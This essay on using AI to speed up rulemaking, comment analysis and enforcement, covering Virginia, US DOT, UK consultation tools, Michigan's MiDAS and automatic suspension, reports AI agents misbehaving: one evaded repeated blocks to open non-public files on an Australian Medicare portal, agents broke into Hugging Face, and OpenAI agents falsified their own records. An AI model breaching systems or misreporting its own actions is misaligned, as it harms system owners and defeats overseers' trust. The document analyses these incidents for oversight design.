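Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025, according to his office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). Each agency had to use AI to check whether a statute authorised its regulations, whether they duplicated or contradicted other law, how they compared with those of neighbouring states and whether they could be shorter. Vulcan Technologies supplied the software, according to the magazine Reason.

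Reeve Bull, who ran the state's regulatory office, explained the method at a conference in the same month. The software compares a regulation with the statute behind it and flags requirements that don't match the statute, that the statute permits but doesn't demand, or that rest on an outdated statute. According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025), Bull said the software had made collecting other states' rules much faster, but he gave no figure. He also said AI tools sometimes struggle with formal legal text and with imprecise verbs such as "may".

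Virginia made most of its cuts before it started using the AI software. By the time of the conference, officials reading line by line had removed 26.8% of the state's regulatory requirements and about 11.5 million words of guidance. When Youngkin's term ended in January 2026, the amount of guidance removed had reached a little over 12 million words, according to Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management. The office credits AI with accelerating the work. The totals don't show how much time AI saved, how often the software wrongly flagged a provision, or whether any changed regulation took effect sooner.

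Virginia was also looking for rules to remove, which is easier than finding rules that are missing. Software can flag the AI Act's testing exemption because it is in the text. If a law never mentions a danger, the software has no text to flag, and only a comparison with another jurisdiction's laws might reveal the gap. For a new technology, other jurisdictions may not have a rule either.

Even a good comparison doesn't show which rule is better. Bull thinks that if a state with looser rules has no complaints and no evidence of harm, stricter states should review their own. The economist Michael Mandel, who spoke on the same panel, doubted that such data alone could show how strict a rule should be. His doubt is especially relevant to AI, because harm may have gone unrecorded if nobody was required to report it.

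### Twenty minutes to a draft

The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on internal records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to write rules. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, whereas complex rules now take months or years to write. He also said the rules only had to be "good enough".

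At a government department's demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. He entered a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it lacked the legally binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. One demonstration isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows why page count is a poor measure of progress. The department had also used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January.

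The 30 days cover only the work up to a draft rule. The White House must still review the draft, the public must have a chance to comment, and the department must answer the comments and publish a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on federal rulemaking, then normally requires another 30 days before the rule takes effect.

A weak draft can also lose the time it saved if a court strikes down the rule. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, courts expect an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation of its choice. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, warns in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that a court may struggle to review reasoning from a "black box". As a hypothetical example, suppose that AI saves six months of drafting but raises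 the chance that a court strikes down the rule from 10% to 30%, and that starting again takes two years. The added risk then adds an average of 4.8 months, which cancels most of the saving. An agency that measures only its drafting time would miss this delay.

### Testing a rule before it applies

AI could also help officials choose between drafts. *When regulations hinder entrepreneurship, we all lose out* (Nay and Paredes, 2025) proposes that, before adopting a rule, regulators run many scenarios through an AI system that interprets the draft in light of existing law, official guidance, industry practice and court opinions. For a rule requiring companies to disclose information, for example, the system would assess which disclosures would comply and how different audiences might react.

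John Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance. Troy Paredes, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, also works there, according to Norm Ai (2026). Both would profit if regulators adopted the idea, so claims about its benefits need independent evidence.

Their example combines two tasks of very different difficulty. Working out whether a given act would comply is mostly a matter of reading the rule. Suppose that a legislature wants developers to report trouble during tests of AI agents and is considering three triggers for a report:

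| Invented case | Serious harm to property | Unauthorised access to someone else's system | Any connection to an address not listed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company and copies data | Unclear | Report | Report |
| An agent reaches the internet, but staff stop it before it breaks into anything | No report | No report | Report |
| A test downloads a harmless update from an unlisted address | No report | No report | Report |

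It is unclear whether the first version covers a case like the July break-in. The second doesn't cover the near-miss, and the third does but also requires a pointless report. A lawyer can quickly check these nine combinations of version and case. With 20 versions and 500 cases, there would be 10,000 combinations, which would take about 830 hours at five minutes each. A model could work through them all quickly and leave the lawyer to check the ones that matter.

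The lawyer's check is necessary because the model's errors would bias the regulator's choice. If the model misjudged 5% of the combinations, or 500 of them, a regulator that simply chose the version with the best total would tend to choose one that the errors made look better than it was.

Predicting how developers would behave under each version is much harder. They might list so many addresses in advance that the third version catches nothing, or move their tests to another country. A language model bases its prediction on what people have written about past behaviour. For a new disclosure duty on banks, it can draw on decades of writing about how banks responded to earlier duties. AI developers have almost no such record, because their duties under the AI Act are so new. The model would have to reason by analogy, perhaps from banks or drug companies, and its answer would not show whether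 the analogy was sound.

If the model is wrong about developers, running the simulation more times doesn't help, because every run has the same error. If 600 of 1,000 simulated developers report an incident, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way, but that margin only measures how consistently the model answers.

Human forecasters have the same problem. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 US climate rule. Later estimates of its compliance costs were well below the first ones, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper. Mandel adds that even for ordinary regulations, governments have very detailed rules but little data on what the rules achieved. A simulation may therefore be no worse than an official's guess, but officials and courts could easily trust it more because it comes with numbers.

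Simulation is more useful for finding loopholes, since a loophole can be worth closing even if it is unlikely to be used. If a simulation suggests that a developer could avoid all reporting by listing every address on the internet, a lawyer can confirm this by reading the draft.

### Sorting 50,000 comments

When a government publishes a draft, tens of thousands of people sometimes respond. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel covered by Government Executive that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. US agencies have used software to sort comments for years, and the UK government has published detailed tests of its own tools.

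Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, generates a list of themes from all the responses to a consultation question. The officials running the consultation can edit the list, and the tool then assigns themes to every response. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 reviewers checked its output for 87,738 responses.

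The evaluation uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct themes that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and a reviewer thinks A, B and C are right, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and the F1 score is 0.8. Consult's F1 score averaged 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while two reviewers compared with each other scored 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that the tool is at least as good as people.

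The test's design doesn't support that conclusion. The reviewers corrected themes that Consult had already assigned, rather than assigning their own from scratch. When two people correct the same text differently, each result tends to be closer to the original than to the other, whatever the quality of the original. Reviewers may also have let doubtful themes stand, since they spent 19 seconds or less on half of the responses.

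In the same test, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed a theme more often than it wrongly added one. The errors barely changed the ranking of the common themes, with only 4 of 140 moving by more than two places.

The UK's transport ministry ran a fairer test of a similar tool. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's results with those of people who had not seen them, and also with those of reviewers who started from the tool's work:

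| Measure | People worked separately | People corrected the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two columns cover different consultations, and the tool improved between some of them, so the difference isn't due only to reviewers starting from the tool's work. But the Department for Transport acknowledges that starting from it can sway reviewers, so the left-hand column is the better guide to how the tool performs alone. There it missed 41 of 165 themes, and about half of the themes it proposed matched none that people had found. These may include both real points that people overlooked and inventions. The test doesn't show which are which, partly because another language model decided which themes matched.

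These results justify the ministry's practice of having people read a random sample of responses before they approve the list of themes. If a theme is missing from the list, the tool can't assign it to any response. The tool also lists rare themes separately, which matters for technical rules, where one engineer's comment may be more useful than a thousand copies of a form letter.

The Department for Transport estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, where analysis by hand can take months. Think Digital Partners (2025), a trade publication, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours is the total, the experts averaged less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them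 all.

Saving weeks on the analysis of consultation comments is a real gain, but that time can easily be lost waiting for a legislature to act. The water review informed a decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat, which was created by statute, so abolishing it requires another statute. Consult's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, also came early in the process. When DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, published the results, the Scottish government had not yet published its response, and a bill was to follow.

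### Approval within minutes

O'Keefe and Frazier imagine companies and regulators both using AI in consultations on proposed rules. A company's compliance system would identify how a proposed rule affected the company and could write a comment on it. The regulator's system would collect and analyse the comments. Because both systems could work fast, the regulator could consult on many versions of a rule instead of one.

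If developers used AI systems to comment on draft rules, officials would get information they rarely have, such as what each of three possible reporting triggers would cost a particular developer. But a company's system would presumably produce comments that favor the company, and officials would still need a way to check its cost figures. Ten developers could submit comments on 20 versions of a rule in a day, while the people whom an AI system might harm usually have no such system to write comments for them.

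The exchange could continue after the rule takes effect. In *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), Nay and Paredes propose "preclearance" agents, which would tell a business within minutes whether a planned activity appeared lawful. A developer might ask whether the rules allow a test that gives an AI agent internet access. The regulator's agent would apply the rule to the developer's description and give one of four answers, with an explanation: the activity is approved, the regulator's agent needs more information, the activity raises concerns, or a person has to decide.

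Quick answers would help small firms without lawyers and might prevent some violations. But an answer can only be as good as the firm's description of its plan, and a firm could keep rewording that description until the agent approved. If the agent wrongly approved an unlawful plan 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, a firm that tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. Attempts at the same plan would probably not be fully independent, but a firm that learned from each explanation might have a higher chance.

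A regulator could guard against this by keeping a record of every request. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest, however, that human regulators should read what a company tells such an agent only if it becomes relevant to a dispute, so that companies can ask without fear. The system could serve both aims by counting each firm's attempts and alerting a person to unusual persistence without revealing the contents. Whether software may grant a binding approval at all is a legal question.

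Preclearance happens before anyone suffers harm, so it doesn't speed up the correction of harm that has already begun. It could even slow correction if a developer responded to an investigation by citing the agent's approval.

### Public Citizen's objections

The American consumer group Public Citizen opposes AI at every stage of federal rulemaking. In the group's May 2026 memo, *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry doubts that AI saves time. A person would have to check every item the model relied on and search for what it had left out, which she thinks would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves.

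The British results suggest that she is wrong about comments, because a reviewer has all the material and can check a typical response in seconds. Her argument is more convincing for drafting. If a draft omits a study or an exception, only someone who knows the subject well would notice. The US Department of Transportation has lost many such people. Its workforce of 57,000 shrank by nearly 4,000 in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers, according to ProPublica.

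Skerry also compares language models to a phone's predictive text and concludes that they can't reason well enough to write rules. This underrates current models, which did much of the investigating after the Hugging Face break-in. But her point about values doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Deciding whether near-miss reports are worth the burden on developers means choosing between competing interests, and someone has to be accountable for that choice.

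Her third concern is public participation. Officials who read only a summary may engage less with what people wrote, and AI makes it easy to flood a consultation with comments. She reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The comments may not have decided the outcome, but a tool that ranks themes by frequency would have ranked their objections first.

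Officials could also use such tools to ignore public comments. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT to judge in under 120 characters whether research grants involved diversity programmes they wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the panel covered by Government Executive that the staff could just as easily have deleted every comment that mentioned race.

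Proponents answer that people still make the decisions. Bull and Mandel both insisted on this, and DSIT promises that officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. This review protects the public against a tool's mistakes if officials read enough of the original responses, but it doesn't stop officials from removing an unwelcome theme when they approve the list. Publishing the removed themes along with the responses would let outsiders check for this.

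Skerry writes that agencies rarely lack ideas for rules, and that their biggest obstacle is corporate and political opposition to finishing them. This applies to every tool in this process. With the AI Act's testing exemption, for example, a draft from Gemini would not have resolved the indecision of the European Commission's leaders.

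## Which legal decisions can be automated

Narrowing the AI Act's testing exemption requires a political decision, but applying an existing rule to a particular developer requires legal decisions, some of which are easier to automate than others.

| Act | Example | What the law typically demands |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a possible breach | Software flags a test that contacted an unlisted address | Authority to collect the data |
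| Recommending action | Software proposes suspending the model | Reasons that an official can check |
| Imposing a binding order | The regulator suspends the model | Legal authority, notice, a chance to reply, and reasons |
| Hearing an appeal | A court decides whether the suspension was lawful | An independent judge, a hearing for both sides, and reasons that a higher court can review |

The more serious a decision's consequences, the stricter the requirements for automating it. An alert doesn't affect a developer until someone acts on it, but an order can take a product off the market. An appeal also needs someone who had no part in the order, because if the software that recommended a suspension were also used to decide the appeal, it would probably repeat any mistake.

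AI is best established in the first act. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes a trial at the US Environmental Protection Agency in which software helped choose the sites to inspect. Detection of violations of a waste law improved by 47%. Karanicolas wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

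An old legal maxim, that a delegate cannot delegate, is an obstacle to automating binding orders. According to Law360 Canada's *AI use by tribunals and judges*, the maxim will probably become more important as courts review decisions made by AI. If a legislature gives an authority the power to suspend a model, it hasn't necessarily allowed the authority to pass that power on to software, though a statute could allow this explicitly.

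Canada's rules for government software also get stricter as the stakes rise. When little is at stake, a department can give a general explanation of common results. For the most serious decisions, it needs human involvement, peer review, a meaningful explanation of any adverse result, and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Suspending a widely used model would surely count as one of these decisions.

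The distinction between recommending and deciding is less clear than it looks in the table. Karanicolas points out that even early research support can shape the final decision, and that people tend to defer to automated recommendations, so he treats the software's influence as a spectrum. If the software selects the evidence, proposes the suspension and drafts the reasons, an official who signs after two minutes has only formally made the decision.

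### Treating AI like a government agency

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, sees the same problem in delegating to AI, and looks to American administrative law for conditions:

- The AI gets a specific and limited task, with guidance as clear as the "intelligible principle" that Congress has to give an agency.
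- People keep the most important choices, such as when a risk counts as critical, or at least give the AI detailed instructions and supervise it closely.
- The AI follows a fixed procedure, considers the whole record and gives its true reasons, not a justification that it made up afterwards.
- The public can take part, and the AI has to address what people tell it.

Caputo gives two mild examples, neither of which involves punishing anyone. An AI might propose the threshold at which a model needs a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. An AI might also decide how a company divides its safety testing among risks, with human approval for large shifts.

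An order to suspend a model is harder to automate. The rule "suspend any model that is too dangerous" would give the AI almost no guidance. The rule "disconnect any test that contacts an unlisted address" is specific enough, but it covers only a small part of what a regulator has to decide. The developer would need a chance to reply before a longer suspension, and a person should make any order that affects millions of users.

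The demand for true reasons is the hardest to meet, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to inspect an AI's reasoning better than anyone can inspect an official's. They may, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in July, so an overseer shouldn't trust an AI's account of itself without checking it.

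Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is less hopeful about procedure. He argues that courts and Congress have responded to increasingly complex agencies by adding procedural requirements, which slow the agencies down without ensuring democratic control. If he is right, applying similar requirements to AI could bring back some of the delay that AI was supposed to remove.

### Treating AI like a thermometer

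Coglianese, who also described the old way of sorting public comments, sets a lower bar. An official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, only that it measures accurately. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, thinks agencies could justify decisions by machine-learning software in much the same way. An agency would have to:

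- describe the type of algorithm and the data it uses
- disclose the objective, which has to be precise enough to express mathematically and consistent with the statute
- show that it considered the main design options
- show by testing that the software does at least as well as the existing process.

To test the software, officials could decide a random sample of cases in the usual way while the software decides the same ones. A panel of experts could then examine the cases where the results differ.

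American courts decide how much procedure a person is due using a test from the 1976 Supreme Court decision *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh the person's interest, the errors that more procedure would prevent, and the cost to the government. Coglianese expects automation to do well on errors and cost. Human decisions can be very inconsistent. Among the 15 most active judges in one US Social Security office, some granted less than 10% of disability claims and others more than 90%. He therefore opposes a right to a human decision and instead proposes a right to human empathy, so that people can still talk to someone who listens.

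His conditions fit disability claims better than suspensions. The Social Security Administration handles up to 2.5 million disability claims a year, which is enough to test software on. The European Commission's power to restrict general-purpose models is so new that there are few if any past orders for comparison. The Commission could test whether software correctly detects a connection to an unlisted address, because that resembles reading a temperature, but it couldn't yet test whether software correctly determines when such a connection justifies a suspension.

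Some disputes also concern what the law means. For example, good test results would not settle whether an exemption covers a particular experiment. Karanicolas notes that since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, American courts no longer give significant deference to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

*Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021) is more sceptical than Coglianese's article. It argues that AI conflicts with critical norms of administrative law, which will limit agencies' most ambitious uses of it for now. That seems the better forecast for suspension orders. Coglianese makes a good case for letting software establish facts, but his conditions rule out most of the judgments a regulator would need it to make.

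### Michigan's 40,000 automatic fraud findings

Coglianese wants agencies to test their software before it replaces the existing process. MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, is an example of software that didn't work. It could find people guilty of benefit fraud without any human involvement.

MiDAS compared what people had reported with their employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two differed. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits, as a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

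The comparison was often wrong because MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the remaining nine weeks. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $400 in each of those nine weeks. Australia's Robodebt scheme later made a similar mistake with annual income.

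The agency eventually reviewed its fraud findings from about two years. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article for IEEE Spectrum:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were false. People could have to repay the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

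An accusation could become a finding in ten days, but correcting the errors took years. The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and finished its review in 2017. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, nine years after MiDAS started. The courts spent part of that time deciding whether the victims could sue the state for damages.

If a regulator also speeds up its accusations and orders without adding appeal judges, appeals form a queue and errors take longer to correct. MiDAS alone produced roughly 1,700 findings a month. Suppose that half of these people had appealed and that the judges could decide 400 cases a month. The backlog would have grown by 450 a month and reached 10,800 after two years. Even if the agency had then switched the software off, the judges would have needed another 27 months to clear it.

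### What a human signature adds

Michigan cases that involved a person had a much lower error rate than those that didn't, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their error rate was still 44%, which is far too high and suggests that adding a person to the process doesn't make it safe.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how people respond to mistaken advice from an AI system. The experiment compared members of the general public with participants from the US military academy at West Point, and recorded whether they switched their answers on a task when given the system's recommendations. Following incorrect advice counted as automation bias, while algorithm aversion means being unwilling to rely on an algorithm even when it helps.

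| | General public | West Point |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 9.0% (143 cases) | 3.9% (20 cases) |
| Algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Too little trust was a much more common problem than too much. A reviewer with too little trust might block many justified suspensions, which also causes delays. However, the experiment tested only whether people follow wrong information. It didn't test whether they notice what the AI has left out, such as evidence in the developer's favour, which is probably harder.

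Judges in real courts did not benefit much from AI advice either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a comparison between judges who saw recommendations from a tool that assesses defendants' risk and a control group that did not. Those who saw them followed the tool 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from the control group's.

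Automation bias depends partly on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result and an incentive to finish quickly. This is encouraging for specialists at the AI Office, provided they aren't also under pressure to finish quickly.

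Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, explain that a reviewer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to intervene. A reviewer without that power is responsible for preventing harm but has no means of doing so, which creates an illusion of human control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should train on cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, see the system's confidence level when they decide, and be able to overrule it without hurting their careers if doing so makes them miss a productivity target.

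The AI Act has similar rules for high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that the Act requires the people overseeing these systems to be aware of the danger of over-reliance and able to disregard or reverse a result. These rules are sensible, but an official who knows about the danger can still rely too much on a system.

An overseer could measure how many errors the reviewers catch by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong draft order to the ones they review. Suppose that 5% of the software's real drafts are wrong. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 1% of all drafts will still be wrong after review. If they catch only 20%, 4% will still be wrong, and requiring a reviewer's signature will have prevented few errors. The overseer would also have to check some cases in which the software proposed no action. *Beyond accuracy* (2026)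 makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

Karanicolas warns that careful review may take as many hours as making the decision without AI. He suggests that agencies should use AI only as a research tool for some highly sensitive decisions.

### Knowing when to switch it off

Karanicolas also considers why agencies keep using software that doesn't work. They have already paid for it, and admitting a fault could weaken their position in every pending appeal that involves it. But the longer they wait, the more decisions may be called into question if a court eventually finds the software unreliable.

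Agencies also see some errors more easily than others. His example is software that assesses criminal defendants. If it recommends releasing someone who then commits another crime, the mistake is obvious. If it recommends jail for someone harmless, nobody finds out, because the person was never free to show they would stay out of trouble. Suspending AI models has the same problem. The overseer would hear about harmful models it failed to suspend, but it couldn't observe whether a suspended model would have been harmless. If developers of the oversight software learned only from this record, they would probably make it too quick to suspend models.

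He recommends that agencies plan how to retire a system before they start using it. He also suggests that exceeding a certain number of successful appeals could trigger a new risk assessment. That would be a useful safeguard against another MiDAS if people know about the decision and can afford to appeal.

*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, a recommendation ACUS adopted on 12 December 2024, advises agencies to consider whether a tool would shift decisions from people to software, to train the staff who use it and to provide a way to complain. It also advises that when an agency notifies a company of an action, the notice should mention any algorithmic tool that provided a "meaningful basis" for the action. This applies even during an investigation, so some duty to give notice would begin well before a binding order.

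ACUS left out two of Karanicolas's stronger ideas, which were to plan for a tool's retirement and to prohibit some sensitive uses. Its recommendations are only advisory, and this one drew partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked the month after ACUS issued the recommendation.

### Suspending first and reviewing within a day

An overseer could let software impose a short, limited measure and have a person review it promptly. US stock exchanges already use a similar measure. At most times of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index triggers an automatic 15-minute halt in trading. The halt involves no accusation, applies to all traders alike and ends automatically. A measure against a single AI developer would need more safeguards.

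The law sometimes allows authorities to act before a hearing. Under EU product rules that the AI Act extends to developers of general-purpose models, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. These rules don't expressly allow software to decide which cases are urgent.

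Two US Supreme Court cases from 1979 show how much a prompt hearing after a suspension matters. In *Mackey v. Montrym*, the Court allowed Massachusetts to suspend the licences of drivers who refused a breath test, partly because they could get a hearing the same day. In *Barry v. Barchi*, New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional because it didn't assure him of a prompt hearing afterwards.

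Whether an automatic measure is worthwhile depends on how often the alerts are right and on what each kind of mistake costs. It makes sense if

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability that the alert is genuine, H is the net harm that the measure prevents per hour if it is, and C is the hourly cost of stopping something harmless. If one alert in ten is genuine, H has to be more than nine times C.

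Whether automation is justified depends heavily on what the software can stop. Suppose that suspending a popular chatbot costs its users and developer €1 million an hour, while disconnecting one test from the internet costs €1,000. If one alert in ten is genuine, automatic suspension is justified only if the chatbot would be doing more than €9 million of harm an hour. For the test, the threshold is only €9,000 an hour, which a break-in at another company could easily exceed. Automatic measures therefore suit narrow interventions, and people should decide on anything that affects the public.

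The time until review doesn't appear in the inequality because both sides grow with it, but it determines how much a mistake costs. Wrongly disconnecting the test costs €24,000 if a person reviews the measure after one day and €240,000 after ten. The measure should therefore expire after 24 hours unless an official confirms it and gives reasons. Automatic expiry would make a late response count against the overseer, whereas in Michigan people were penalized when they didn't answer within ten days.

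If too many alerts arrive at once, a justified measure may expire before anyone has looked at it, and a developer or its agents could try to cause this with false alarms. The overseer needs enough reviewers for busy days. If each case takes one reviewer four hours, three reviewers can handle six measures in an eight-hour day. Someone also has to be on duty at weekends, which is when the July attack took place.

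An automatic disconnection might have stopped those agents before they reached Hugging Face, though it would also have interrupted some tests. The European Commission couldn't have ordered one at the time, but OpenAI could have set one up itself.

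## How much time AI tools save overall

An AI tool that reads the evidence in an hour instead of a week shortens the reading but not the wait for a reply, a hearing or a vote. If AI speeds up one part of a process and the rest takes as long as before,

new time = T × (1 − p + p/k),

where T is the original time, p is the share of it that AI can do, and k is how many times faster AI does that share. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

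Suppose a case takes 100 days and AI can do half the work. If AI is ten times faster, the case takes 55 days, and if AI is a hundred times faster, it takes 50.5. It can never take less than 50 days, because AI doesn't speed up the other half. As AI gets faster, the share of the work it can do soon matters more than its speed. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, took 44 days even though AI let the investigators finish their on-site work in six.

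Only work that the rest of the case has to wait for counts towards p. If a regulator must give a developer a month to reply and uses that month to analyse documents, finishing the analysis early does not shorten the case.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. An agent running on the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent got around repeated blocks and opened non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

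A minister later gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Most of these dates come from the summary in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 55 | 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in |
| 84 | 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
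| 85 | 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 89 | 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 93 | 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 110 | 6 October | Parliament holds a hearing |

The timeline doesn't separate analysis from waiting, so the calculation has to assume a split. If 30 of the 110 days were analysis, then p, the share of time spent on analysis, is about 0.27. Making the analysis ten times faster would cut the total to 83 days, and making it instant would cut it to 80.

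Thirty days is probably an overestimate of how long the analysis took. Only 26 days passed between OpenAI's email and the hearing, so a 30-day analysis would have to include at least four days of work inside OpenAI before the government knew anything. If the analysis took 15 days, doing it ten times faster would have saved less than two weeks.

### Earlier discovery or faster notice

The longest delays came before the government heard about the break-in. One remedy would be a duty to notify the owner of an affected system within 72 hours of discovering a break-in. EU data protection law already sets a similar deadline for telling the authorities about breaches of personal data. Another would be for OpenAI to discover such break-ins sooner. If the later steps had taken just as long, these changes would have had the following effects:

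| Change | Days saved | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 110 |
| Notice within 72 hours of 12 August | 26 | 84 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 27 | 83 |
| Instant analysis | 30 | 80 |
| Discovery on day 1, notice 29 days later as before | 54 | 56 |
| Discovery on day 1 and notice within 72 hours | 80 | 30 |

Earlier discovery would have saved twice as much time as faster analysis. The notice duty would have saved about as much as faster analysis, and it doesn't require AI. The duty might have saved more, because 12 August is the latest OpenAI could have known, and it may have known earlier. The savings from faster analysis don't simply add to the others, because OpenAI may have done some of its analysis between discovery and notice.

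AI could help people discover incidents earlier. OpenAI found the break-in by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far more than people could read. A list of permitted addresses might not have raised an alarm, because an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit a public statistics portal. The better warning sign was that the agent kept running into blocks and looking for ways around them. A model that reads logs while the agents are working could plausibly detect this, though it would also flag agents that were only struggling with a badly built website.

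AI would have saved less time at Services Australia. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and they opened the email about 35 hours after it arrived. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the mailbox also receives hoaxes. Software could have moved OpenAI's email to the top within minutes, saving about a day and a half. That is little more than 1% of the total, but such a tool would be cheap.

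The 29 days between 12 August and OpenAI's email are harder to blame on a lack of technology. According to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with a "Slow Track" for cases that affect other organisations. Tom's Hardware points out that this appears to build in delay for security reasons. It makes sense to keep a security flaw from the public until it is repaired, but the system's owner has to make the repair, which is a reason to tell the owner quickly.

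The result also depends on when the correction process ends. Taking the portal offline on day 89 protected the portal, but neither that step nor the hearing protected other systems from OpenAI's agents. The Australian government intends to introduce a bill on AI standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the broadcaster ABC. If the law took effect at the end of March 2027, the process would have lasted 286 days. Even instant analysis would then save only the assumed 30 days, about a tenth of the total. A new law may well be necessary, because government sources initially thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken an existing one.

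### Delays set by law

The law itself sets some delays. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission could enforce them a year after that. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The postponed rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

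If a developer breached its duties in August 2025, the Commission could not use its enforcement powers for another year. If the Commission spent 30 days of that year analysing the breach, doing the same work in an afternoon would not have brought a fine forward.

These delays give companies time to prepare. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. A legislature that wants faster correction could shorten the transition for urgent duties, such as reporting incidents, and leave companies more time for the rest.

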